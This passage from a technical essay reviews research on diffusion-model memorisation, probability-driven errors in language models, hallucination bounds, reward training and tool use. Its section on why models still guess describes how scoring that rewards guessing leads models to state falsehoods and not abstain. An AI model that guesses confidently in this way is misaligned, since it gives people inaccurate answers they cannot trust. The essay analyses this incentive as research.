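Pooling layers shrink the image inside the network, so adding one widens the area that can affect each output pixel. Channels are the features the network computes at each position, and circular padding treats opposite edges of the image as neighbours. These changes determined whether the model copied existing images, produced new ones or failed, though none of them would look important to a user.

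Levine and Weiss also prove a simple case, in which a network limited to linear operations learns only the average of the training images and how pairs of pixels vary together. Two quite different datasets that match on those quantities therefore give the same output distribution. It is true that such a network "learned from the data", but that description omits which features of the data it was able to learn. The experiments used small datasets and produced images well below the current standard, so they show that architecture can matter this much, but not how much it matters in a commercial system.

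### Mosaics of training images

Kamb and Ganguli went further and predicted individual images. They started from two restrictions on a convolutional network: each output pixel depends only on nearby pixels, and the network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. They then calculated the best possible noise remover under those restrictions. Its formula is almost the same as the exact solution's, but it compares small patches instead of whole images. Different parts of a picture can therefore end up matching patches from different training images, and from different places within them.

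In their simplest example, the training set is one black image and one white image. The exact solution can generate only those two. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the local version can generate any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel matches the majority colour of the patch around it. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same static to their formula and to trained networks, then compared the results pixel by pixel. The formula required no training, although they set its patch size at each stage to match the networks. On four sets of small images, the median *r*² (where 1 is a perfect match) ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 in their main comparisons. The formula also reproduced the networks' errors, such as trousers with three legs. In the late stages of generation, the patches are less than about five pixels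 wide, so one part of the picture can become a leg regardless of how many legs are elsewhere.

The sceptic's premises about mechanism and reach are almost literally true of these networks. They rely on which pixels occur near one another, and they recombine pieces of their training images. But recombination at this scale can still produce a vast number of new pictures, many of them far from any training image.

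The theory fits less well once a network includes attention, which lets distant parts of an image affect one another. On one such network, the theory's median *r*² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact solution that only copies. The network often seemed to turn the predicted mosaic into a coherent object, and the theory doesn't explain how. Levine and Weiss add that locality cannot be the full explanation even without attention, because some of their networks used equally large areas of the image and still generated very different faces.

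### Stopping before the copies appear

Even a network that can memorise its training set takes time to do so. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, tracked this using greyscale images of faces, 32 by 32 pixels in size, with training sets of 128 to 32,768 images. In their main experiment, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set. Copying began only after about 300 steps per training image, or about 300,000 steps for a set of 1,000 and 3 million for 10,000. Between those two points, the network generated good images of new faces.

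Bonnaire and colleagues found that networks start copying training images later when the dataset is larger, even if every training step uses the whole dataset. Each image then appears once per step whatever the dataset's size, which rules out the explanation that a network has to see each image a certain number of times before it memorises it. Their explanation is that networks learn smooth functions before irregular ones. The smooth part of the exact solution is close to the true score and nearly the same for any large sample of faces. Networks learn the irregular part, which singles out individual images, later. This accounts for the delay, but it doesn't explain why a smooth approximation should produce a convincing face.

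Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, argue that big models rarely copy their training data largely because developers stop training long before copying would start. They confirmed that copying starts late in networks of up to 201 million parameters trained on small colour photographs. Larger networks began to copy sooner but also generated better images before that point, so a simple ratio of network size to data cannot explain both effects. In one representative run, image quality improved, got worse and then improved again. Marion and Wu could not explain this, and they did not see it in similar experiments on another dataset. They consider the main open question to be what a network learns before it starts copying.

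Other recent papers suggest that even the first question may still be open. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) calls it unresolved whether diffusion models truly generalise. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) reports that in state-of-the-art models, the gap in denoising error between training images and unseen ones grows throughout training, whether or not the model produces copies. A model that produces no copies may therefore still retain traces of individual training images. Most of the theory also concerns models without prompts. According to *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026), memorisation remains largely unexplored in conditional models, which include text-to-image systems.

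### Physical motion in generated video

Video makes it easier to tell whether a generator has learned a general rule or is imitating a similar training example, because physics determines what should happen next. In early 2025, Saman Motamed and colleagues released Physics-IQ, a set of filmed experiments with solids, fluids, light, magnets and heat. They gave video generators the start of each scene and compared the continuation with the real footage. The models, which included OpenAI's Sora and Runway's generator, got some scenes right but did poorly overall, and the most realistic-looking videos were not the most physically accurate. These results are weak evidence about current models.

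In a study released in late 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues removed much of the uncertainty about training data by training diffusion models on simulated videos of simple shapes that moved and collided according to known laws. The models predicted motion accurately for situations within the range of their training, and they improved at new combinations of familiar elements with larger-scale training. When speeds or sizes fell outside that range, the models failed, and their output tended to follow the closest training example, matched mainly by colour, then size, then speed, then shape. Colour would not have affected the predictions of a model that had learned the law of motion. The careful version of the reach premise, that models succeed near their training data and fail further away, was correct for these models at least.

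## Errors that the description predicts

Pretraining pushes a language model to give high probability to text that people actually write. A model should therefore do better when the right answer is an ordinary piece of text than when it is a strange one, even in tasks where that ought to make no difference. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested this prediction on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. (Autoregression means predicting each item in a sequence from the items before it.)

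### Improbable answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Rot-13, which uses a shift of 13, turns "own" into "bja". Each coded letter stands for exactly one plain letter, so decoding doesn't require guessing what the message is likely to be.

McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from an online news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made improbable versions by putting in unlikely words and shuffling the result, which gave "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Given encoded versions of both sets, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences but only 13% of the improbable ones. Other tasks with a single correct answer showed the same pattern.

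| Task for GPT-4 | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping "a", "an" and "the" with the word before | 83% | 2% |
| Joining the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

In the last task, the probable answers were common words such as "STOPPED", and the improbable answers were rare words such as "GAMELIN". The article-swapping gap is harder to interpret because the inputs became less probable along with the answers.

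McCoy and colleagues explain the pattern with Bayes' rule:

*P*(answer | input) ∝ *P*(input | answer) × *P*(answer)

For a cipher, the first factor on the right should determine the answer, since only one sentence produces a given coded text. But a network estimates that factor imperfectly, so several candidates remain plausible and the second factor influences the choice. Suppose the coded letters favour "owl" over "own" by 10 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times as probable at the end of "building a bridge of their". The product favours "own" by 100 to 1. GPT-4 made this mistake on a sentence that ended in "owl", and in another it turned "otters" into "others". McCoy and colleagues claim that the network's errors should resemble those of a system that computes the two factors separately, not that the network itself does so.

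Rot-13 is an unusually clean test because the same operation, shifting each letter by 13 places, both encodes and decodes. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences but encoded only 21% of them. The main difference is that decoding produces English and encoding produces gibberish. McCoy and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so these errors come from the learned distribution and not from a random draw.

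GPT-4 showed a similar effect when it counted the words in lists of 1 to 100 words. Its accuracy correlated more strongly with how often each number appears in web text (a rank correlation of 0.84) than with the number's size (0.70). It was better at counting to 100 than to many smaller but rarer numbers, such as 59.

Accuracy also depends on how common a task is. People mostly use shift ciphers with shifts of 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded 82% of ordinary sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It stayed below 3% for every shift other than the three common ones. A general procedure that works for shifts of 1 and 3 would also work for a shift of 2, so GPT-4 was evidently not applying one when it answered straight away.

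GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. Sorting numbers served as a control, because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% for ascending and 80% for descending order, so the difficulty of sorting backwards probably doesn't explain the gap with words.

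In the peer-reviewed version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), McCoy and colleagues report the same kinds of sensitivity across five models, including Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. They did not test people on the same items, but they suspect that people would show weaker versions of some of these effects.

### How much of the effect remains

OpenAI used rewards to train o1, a reasoning model previewed in September 2024, to work through a problem in writing before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of their study on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The model decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. It did almost as well on scrambled sentences as GPT-4 had on ordinary ones, but the gap between the two kinds was no narrower than GPT-4's. It also tended to write more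 hidden reasoning when the answer was improbable. McCoy and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may introduce the same bias, because it is also generated text.

The effect of rare tasks shrank much more. GPT-4 had scored 76% when it joined the first letters of words and 3% when it joined the second letters, while o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. A difference reappeared when McCoy and colleagues made some tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

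Ordinary chatbots of the same period remained very sensitive to how probable the correct answer was. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024 on 25 texts of English words and 25 of nonsense words, encoded by shifting each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, it decoded all the English texts but only 28% of the nonsense ones. With a shift of 9, it decoded 68% and 32%. When GPT-4o had to write a table of letter correspondences before answering, the tables were correct, but at a shift of 9 only 2% of the answers were. Musawi and Lu think the model had memorised the coded forms of common words. It is also possible that a tendency to produce familiar words corrected small slips in the English texts but could not do so in the nonsense ones.

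Nobody appears to have published the same tests on models from 2025 or 2026, and the indirect evidence is mixed. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test of six models, which scored 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with reasoning set to high. The two Claude models made no mistakes in either setting. But the test used only five questions, repeated many times, and didn't compare common answers with rare ones. At 99.3%, too few errors remain to show a pattern.

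Models still make errors on harder ciphers that resemble the earlier ones. According to *Rashid* (2026), when researchers asked GPT-5.1 to decipher Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French text and then translate it into English, it consistently guessed that the hidden language was English. A preference for the most common answer would explain this, but one result can't establish it. On current evidence, models are probably still sensitive to probability, but this now shows up mainly on tasks hard enough to cause errors.

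### Calibration and facts seen once

The probabilistic description also predicts that models will make plausible false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. The argument depends on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain. This doesn't take much skill, since in a town where it rains on 30% of days, she could announce 30% every morning and be perfectly calibrated.

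Pretraining tends to produce calibration as a by-product. Adam Kalai and colleagues give a short argument for this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). One can multiply the probabilities of all responses above a certain threshold by a common factor, then rescale the whole distribution to sum to one. If this lowers the loss, the model was giving that group too much or too little probability, and training has missed an easy improvement. A well-trained network should have few such improvements left.

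Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that a calibrated model will sometimes generate false statements. Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule allows anyone to work out, such as that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. In their idealised setting, every training document is true and states at most one such fact, and the model generates text without a prompt.

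Suppose the training data consists of 10,000 documents with one fact each, and 2,000 of them state a fact that appears in no other document. A document picked at random then has a 20% chance of stating a fact that is missing from the rest. A new document therefore has about a 20% chance of stating a fact that is missing from the training data. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

A calibrated model has to match that rate, so it gives about 80% of its probability to facts it has seen and 20% to statements it has not. Nothing in the data separates the true unseen statements from the false ones, and there are vastly more false ones, since Wilkins could have eaten countless other lunches. Almost all of the 20% therefore goes to falsehoods. The full bound, which holds for at least 99% of training sets, is

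error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √*n*

where *n* is the number of training documents. With 10,000 documents, the last term is 7 ÷ 100, or 0.07. A perfectly calibrated model with an almost unlimited supply of possible falsehoods would then have an error rate of at least 13%. With a million documents and the same share of facts seen once, the last term falls to 0.007 and the bound rises to 19.3%. (Kalai and Vempala's explanation of the formula has 60 and 6 in place of 300 and 7, which would change these figures only slightly.)

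The result doesn't depend on the network's design and would hold even if the training data contained no errors. It fits what McCoy and colleagues found when they asked GPT-4 for the birthdays of public figures. The model was 99% accurate for the people mentioned most often in web text and 23% accurate for those mentioned least.

The bound doesn't explain every kind of false statement. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, and a court fined lawyers $5,000 for citing cases that did not exist. But Kalai and Vempala point out that a real publication usually appears in many places, such as indexes and its authors' web pages, so the bound doesn't explain why models invent references. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. The bound also doesn't cover arithmetic and other systematic facts, which a model can get right by learning the rule.

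A model can also avoid these errors by giving up calibration. A model that only repeated facts from its training data would never state a falsehood in Kalai and Vempala's setting, but it would give those facts too much probability. Another way to avoid the errors is to answer "I don't know". The 2025 paper therefore states that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

### Why models still guess

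If a model can abstain, its developers need to make abstaining worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common ways of grading models reward guessing instead. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model might answer 600 reliably and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model that guesses when it is unsure will score about 640 and make about 360 false statements. A model that abstains when it is unsure will score 600 and make none, so developers who choose by score will choose the model that guesses.

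A scoring rule that penalizes wrong answers can make abstaining better than guessing. If a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point and abstaining scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of success scores 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.25, or −0.125 points on average. Under this rule, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of success is above 20%.

This account of the incentive is convincing, but it doesn't show how many of current models' errors the incentive causes. It also relies little on the probabilistic description. Students guess on exams that don't penalise wrong answers too, and their guessing isn't evidence that they are next-token predictors.

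### What a model's confidence is about

The probability of a token is not the same as the probability that a claim is true. The two are nearly equal in a multiple-choice test, because the possible answers are single letters and the letter that follows a question in an answer key is normally the correct one. They can differ much more in ordinary prose, where the same claim can be worded in many ways. A model asked for the capital of Australia might divide its probability between "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". Each wording could have a modest probability even if the model almost never names another city.

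Kalai and Vempala therefore define calibration over pieces of information rather than tokens. They note that a three-word n-gram model is naturally calibrated at the token level but mostly produces gibberish.

*Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), from the AI company Kensho, gives an example in which GPT-4o completes a story about someone drawing a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones. The model gave "red" a probability of 99.7% as the next word. This is the probability of a word in a story, not an estimate of the chance of drawing a red marble, which is about 50%. Kensho acknowledges that the result on its own is not necessarily bad or surprising.

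What a model writes about its confidence can also differ from the probabilities it assigns. McCoy and colleagues collected 15 wrong answers from GPT-4 on tasks such as counting 29 letters. After each one, they asked it to rate the question's difficulty from 1 to 10, and it answered 1 every time. The sample is small and contains only errors, but it gives good reason not to treat such self-assessments as measures of the model's probabilities.

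OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam matched its accuracy well before post-training with reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, and less well afterwards. Kalai and Vempala consider this consistent with their theory, in which a model can reduce its error rate on arbitrary facts below the bound only by becoming less calibrated. For example, if a fifth of the facts appeared once in the training data and a model stated falsehoods only 5% of the time, its miscalibration would have to be about 15 percentage points, ignoring the correction terms.

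The evidence is suggestive at best, because the exam measured a different kind of calibration from the one in the theorem. Poor calibration also doesn't guarantee fewer errors, since a model can become less calibrated by becoming more confident in its falsehoods.

### Plausibility and truth

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) draw a stronger conclusion from these errors. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, they argue that language models produce plausible explanations but "cannot discern truth". On their account, when a model answers that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the Moon, it is giving the most common continuation of the sentence rather than using knowledge about the landing. They add that a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers.

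A model's training text limits what it can get right, but the trained network may still be able to tell true statements from false ones, even though the training loss doesn't measure truth. Much of what people write depends on what is true, so a network that encoded the facts could predict their text better, and training would favour it without any separate reward for truth. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies that identified false statements from a model's internal state, its token probabilities or its answers to further questions. A model trained only on astrology would give astrological answers, but so would a person who had read nothing else, so the example doesn't settle whether a model can tell true from false.

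It is therefore an empirical question how far a given model separates what is true from what merely sounds right.

### Harder or impossible

McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for language models than others. To show that a task was impossible, they would have had to try every possible prompt, and they mostly used the simplest ones. GPT-4 decoded more ciphers when asked to work step by step, but it still did better on common shifts and probable sentences. Scores on second-letter acronyms rose from 3% to 99.9% within about a year, so it is risky to infer a permanent limit from a low score.

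Even the low scores are evidence against the cruder versions of the sceptical argument. GPT-4 correctly reversed 53% of the scrambled word lists, which are almost certainly not in its training data, so it must have had some method that works on new text. Its cipher results fit the sceptical argument better. McCoy and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had partly memorised how particular words look in rot-13, and its failure on nearly all the other shifts supports this explanation.

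Kalai and Vempala's bound limits what anyone can learn from a given body of text. No reader, however intelligent, could learn what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch if no document recorded it. Kalai and Vempala remark that even an ideal, superintelligent model should hallucinate if its goal were to predict text accurately. A false statement of this kind is therefore not evidence that the model cannot reason.

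## Training by reward, written reasoning and tools

The premise that training fitted the model's distribution to a body of data is accurate for a base model, but in post-training by reward, the model is trained to score well rather than to match a text. The model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable.

### What rewards do to a distribution

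In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score. If one answer scores *d* points higher than the other, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−*d*</sup>), which is about 73% for a one-point lead. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read.

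In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer. The reward is 1 if the final number matches the known solution or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem, then makes those that scored above the group's average more probable and the rest less probable.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write the objective as choosing a new distribution *N* that maximises

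average reward − *β* × *D*(*N* ‖ *B*)

where *B* is the base model's distribution over answers, *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and *β* sets the price of departing from *B*. The best possible *N* multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward *R*:

*N*(*y*) = *B*(*y*) × *e*<sup>*R*(*y*) ÷ *β*</sup> ÷ *Z*

Here *Z* is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one, and *N*\* is this solution. The objective equals *β* log *Z* − *β* × *D*(*N* ‖ *N*\*). The first term does not depend on *N*. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when *N* equals *N*\*, so *N*\* maximizes the objective.

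Suppose a right answer starts with a probability of 0.1 and a wrong one with 0.9. The reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, and *β* is 0.25. The right answer's weight becomes 0.1 × *e*<sup>4</sup>, or 5.46, while the wrong one's stays at 0.9. Dividing by the total of 6.36 gives the right answer a probability of about 0.86. The table shows how the final probability depends on the starting probability and the penalty.

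| Right answer's starting probability | After training, *β* = 0.25 | After training, *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.9996 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00005 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trained model still gives every answer a probability, so the form premise holds. But the 0.86 depends on both the old probability and the reward, weighted by the developers' choice of *β*, so it is not an estimate of how often people would write that answer.

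Aboulalaâ's claim that no term in a language model's objective refers to the world is true of pretraining, but not of training that rewards the model when the programs it writes run correctly.

### Success within many attempts

The formula multiplies probabilities the base model already assigned. This raises the question of whether reward training can add new abilities or only make existing ones more reliable.

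Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that gets a problem right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training only makes such rare successes more frequent, the trained model's lead over the original model should vanish as *k* grows.

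The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts their base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. Results were similar on tests of programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

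Lucky guesses could inflate such scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school arithmetic problems that the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with at least one valid line of reasoning. The same reversal appears in a newer model, Alibaba's open Qwen3-14B. *What Broke & Why* reports that reward training raised its one-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

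The exact solution to the objective raises the chance of success on every problem the base model sometimes solves, so pass@*k* should rise at every *k*. This reversal must therefore come from how real training departs from that solution. One likely reason is that the model uses the same parameters for all problems, so learning a habit that is rewarded on most of them can displace a method needed for a few others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and the trained model solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Average accuracy rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@100 falls from 99% to 50%.

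### Sampling the base model differently

If reward training mostly concentrates probability on good answers the base model already gives, a better decoding rule might do the same without that training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole text to a power and rescales the results to sum to 1. They used a power of 4. The reward formula gives the same distribution if a text's reward is the logarithm of its probability under the base model and *β* is one third.

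Sampling at a low temperature differs from sampling from the power distribution because it sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a text can open with "A", with probability 0.4, or "B", with probability 0.6. "A" has one possible continuation and "B" has two equally likely ones, so the complete texts have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Raising these to the fourth power and rescaling gives "A" a 61% chance. A temperature of 0.25 raises the probabilities of the opening tokens to the fourth power instead, which gives "A" only a 16% chance after rescaling. The power distribution therefore favours an opening that leads to one very probable text over one that leads to several less probable texts.

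Exact sampling would require a sum over all possible continuations. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly picking a random point in the text, rewriting everything after it, and accepting or rejecting the new version according to the probabilities of the old and new versions. This takes almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster and matches or beats the original in 13 of 16 comparisons.

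On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling, which requires no training, and 78.5% after reward training. Lowering the temperature, a setting any developer can change, was enough to reach 69.0%, about two thirds of the gain from reward training. On programming problems, power sampling scored higher than models reward-trained on mathematics, but one of those models was a weak baseline because its score had fallen from 21.3% to 13.4% during that training.

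In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on harder problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. On the 2024 problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 10.0% with ordinary sampling, 9.6% with power sampling and 23.1% after reward training. Their ordinary sampling used a temperature of 0.6, so it already included some of the gain from sharpening. They capped answers at 8,192 tokens, and the share that never reached a final result rose from 12.2% with ordinary sampling to 22.4% with power sampling. A longer limit might help power sampling, but on this evidence sharpening does not explain what reward training does on hard problems.

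### Where the trained model differs

Zhang and colleagues then ran the base and trained models side by side and compared their top choices at each token. They used the trained model's choice where the two differed and sampled from the base model as usual everywhere else. The table gives one-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems.

| How the answer was produced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
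| Base model, starting with the word "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, plus the base model's own top token wherever the two differ | 14.7% |
| Trained model's token wherever the two differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

A single opening word recovered about a third of the gain from training. The trained model began nearly every answer with this word, which seems to lead into a longer, more careful style of solution. The borrowed tokens made up only 4% of the text but recovered 90.5% of the gain.

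The base model can evidently generate most of an answer itself when the trained model chooses certain tokens for it. Still, the "few decisions" in the paper's title amount to about 250 of the 6,217 tokens in an average answer. The method also uses the trained model at every step, so it doesn't show that the base model could find these tokens unaided.

The mixture kept more variety than the trained model. It solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, while the trained model solved 61.4%. This suggests that the loss of coverage is a side effect of current training methods and isn't necessary for higher accuracy.

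### Answers the base model never gives

Training by reward depends on the model sometimes succeeding. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why GRPO stalls on the hardest problems. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, and the algorithm can favour those two over the six failures. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

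Cai and colleagues addressed this by adding solutions from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model being trained could solve, trained it on the stronger model's solutions, and then resumed reward training. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. This is good evidence that the limit can move, but weaker evidence that rewards alone can move it, because the models also learned from the stronger model's solutions. Yue and colleagues likewise found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, raised pass@*k* well above the base model's.

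Other researchers have passed the limit without a teacher. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that it was enough to add training problems the model could already solve. These gave the algorithm something to reward, and the skills carried over to harder tasks on which the model had always failed. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it was given. They periodically replaced the reference model in the penalty with a more recent version, which allows the multipliers in the formula to compound. At a *β* of 0.25, two rounds could multiply the odds of a right answer by about 3,000, compared with 55 for one round.

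The gains from long training are not always new abilities. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. The paper also reports a separate test on 29 arithmetic problems that a base model failed with greedy decoding but solved after reward training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts. But its single attempts already succeeded 23.5% of the time, so these problems were never close to the limit of its abilities.

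The results of reward training also depend on what the model learned beforehand. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with problems that chain several calculations together. When earlier training had included chains of two, reward training extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without those examples, reward training brought no improvement, even though the model could do each calculation separately. Another study, which the paper cites, found that rewards could teach models to combine skills. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows theoretically that when only the final answer earns a reward, improving significantly on the base model can, in the worst case, take exponentially many checked attempts.

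Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Softmax gives every text some probability, so strictly speaking a base model can already produce any proof that fits in its output. Li and Liu therefore propose judging a model by what it can produce within a practical budget of attempts and computation. By that standard, raising an answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in two creates an ability, while raising it from one in ten to one in two counts as reweighting.

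The pessimistic view of reward training does not support scepticism about language models. If base models already produce valid solutions to hard problems, they learned to do so by predicting text, the kind of training that sceptics think cannot produce reasoning.

### Written reasoning as computation

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The probability of an answer is then a sum over every text the model could have written on the way:

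*P*(answer | question) = Σ *P*(reasoning | question) × *P*(answer | question, reasoning)

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of setting up a problem correctly, and that it reaches the right answer 90% of the time when it does and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Its overall probability of reaching the right answer is 50%, but the network never computes this number. It writes out one chain of reasoning and continues from that. There are too many possible chains to add up their probabilities, so developers can only estimate the total by running the model many times and counting how often it answers correctly.

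The form premise still holds here because the question fixes a distribution over answers, but it leaves out the steps that produce the answer. When reward training raises the probability of right answers, it does so by making some kinds of reasoning more common, and developers don't have to specify which kinds.

Writing also lets the network do more work in sequence. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations can build on one another before it produces the next token. Once that token joins the context, the next pass through the layers can build on it. A model with 12 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore apply up to 12,000 layers in sequence.

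Written reasoning helps with tasks such as tracking the order of five cups through a long series of swaps, where each swap acts on the result of the previous one. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for series of every length if it must answer without writing intermediate steps. If the model writes down the new order after each swap, it only has to make one small update at a time.

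William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this precise in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). In their idealised setting, a transformer that can write a number of steps proportional to the input's length can solve the cups task and every other task that needs only a fixed amount of memory. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in the input's length, such as its square or cube, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Computer scientists usually treat these as the problems with practical solutions. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the length, the steps add little to what transformers can solve.

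This result concerns what some setting of the parameters could do, but training might not find that setting. Longer text also does not guarantee more useful computation. Zhang and colleagues found that their trained model wrote about twice as much as the base model and used "Wait" 5.7 times per answer instead of 0.3, but inserting such words into the base model's text by rule did not reproduce the gain. They also cite a study in which suppressing these words shortened answers without reducing accuracy.

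### Tools, feedback and checking

A deployed system often runs the model in a loop. When the model's output contains a request to search a database or run a program, the software carries out the request and adds the result to the context. Lin points out that such a loop can act as a controller that makes decisions, even though each call to the model is still next-token prediction.

The results of these actions come from the environment, not from the model's distribution. The probability of a whole session is the product of the model's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each result. Training determines only the model's probabilities. If the model sends 317 × 846 to a calculator, for example, the calculator returns 268,182 regardless of the probability the model assigns to that number.

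A model that succeeds 1% of the time becomes useful when a system can recognise a correct answer, for instance by running tests on a program. The system can generate many candidates and keep one that passes, so its accuracy approaches the model's pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* samples is correct. Majority voting wouldn't help such a model if a wrong answer was more common than the correct one.

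Some tasks require several rounds of action. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the nationality of a film's director, where the second search needs the name returned by the first. A model that doesn't know the director can't find the nationality by repeating the first search.

Zhai and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to use a search tool and gave it 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, with up to five rounds of search per attempt. It solved 81, compared with 77 before reward training. They conclude that rewards can expand what an agent, a model that acts through tools, can do. The difference is too small to support this conclusion. The model solved five questions only after reward training and one only before it, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 22% of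 the time. On mathematics problems without the tool, it gained three and lost three. The comparison with training on worked examples of the same problems provides stronger evidence. Nine of the chained questions were solvable only after reward training and one only after training on examples, a split that would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in another search agent. After training, the agent's best result in two attempts beat the starting model's best in 16. The paper treats this as evidence of abilities beyond those of the starting model, but reweighting could also produce it. If training raised the chance of success per attempt from 5% to 90%, two attempts would yield at least one success 99% of the time, compared with 56% for 16 attempts by the starting model.

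SWE-bench, a test made from 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests for Python projects, allows a clearer comparison between a system and a single call. John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues report in *SWE-agent* (2024) that GPT-4 Turbo resolved 1.3% of these tasks when it received relevant files and had to write the whole change in one call. The same model resolved 12.5% when it could search the project, edit files, run the code and read the error messages. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, so training cannot explain the difference. Current systems do far better.

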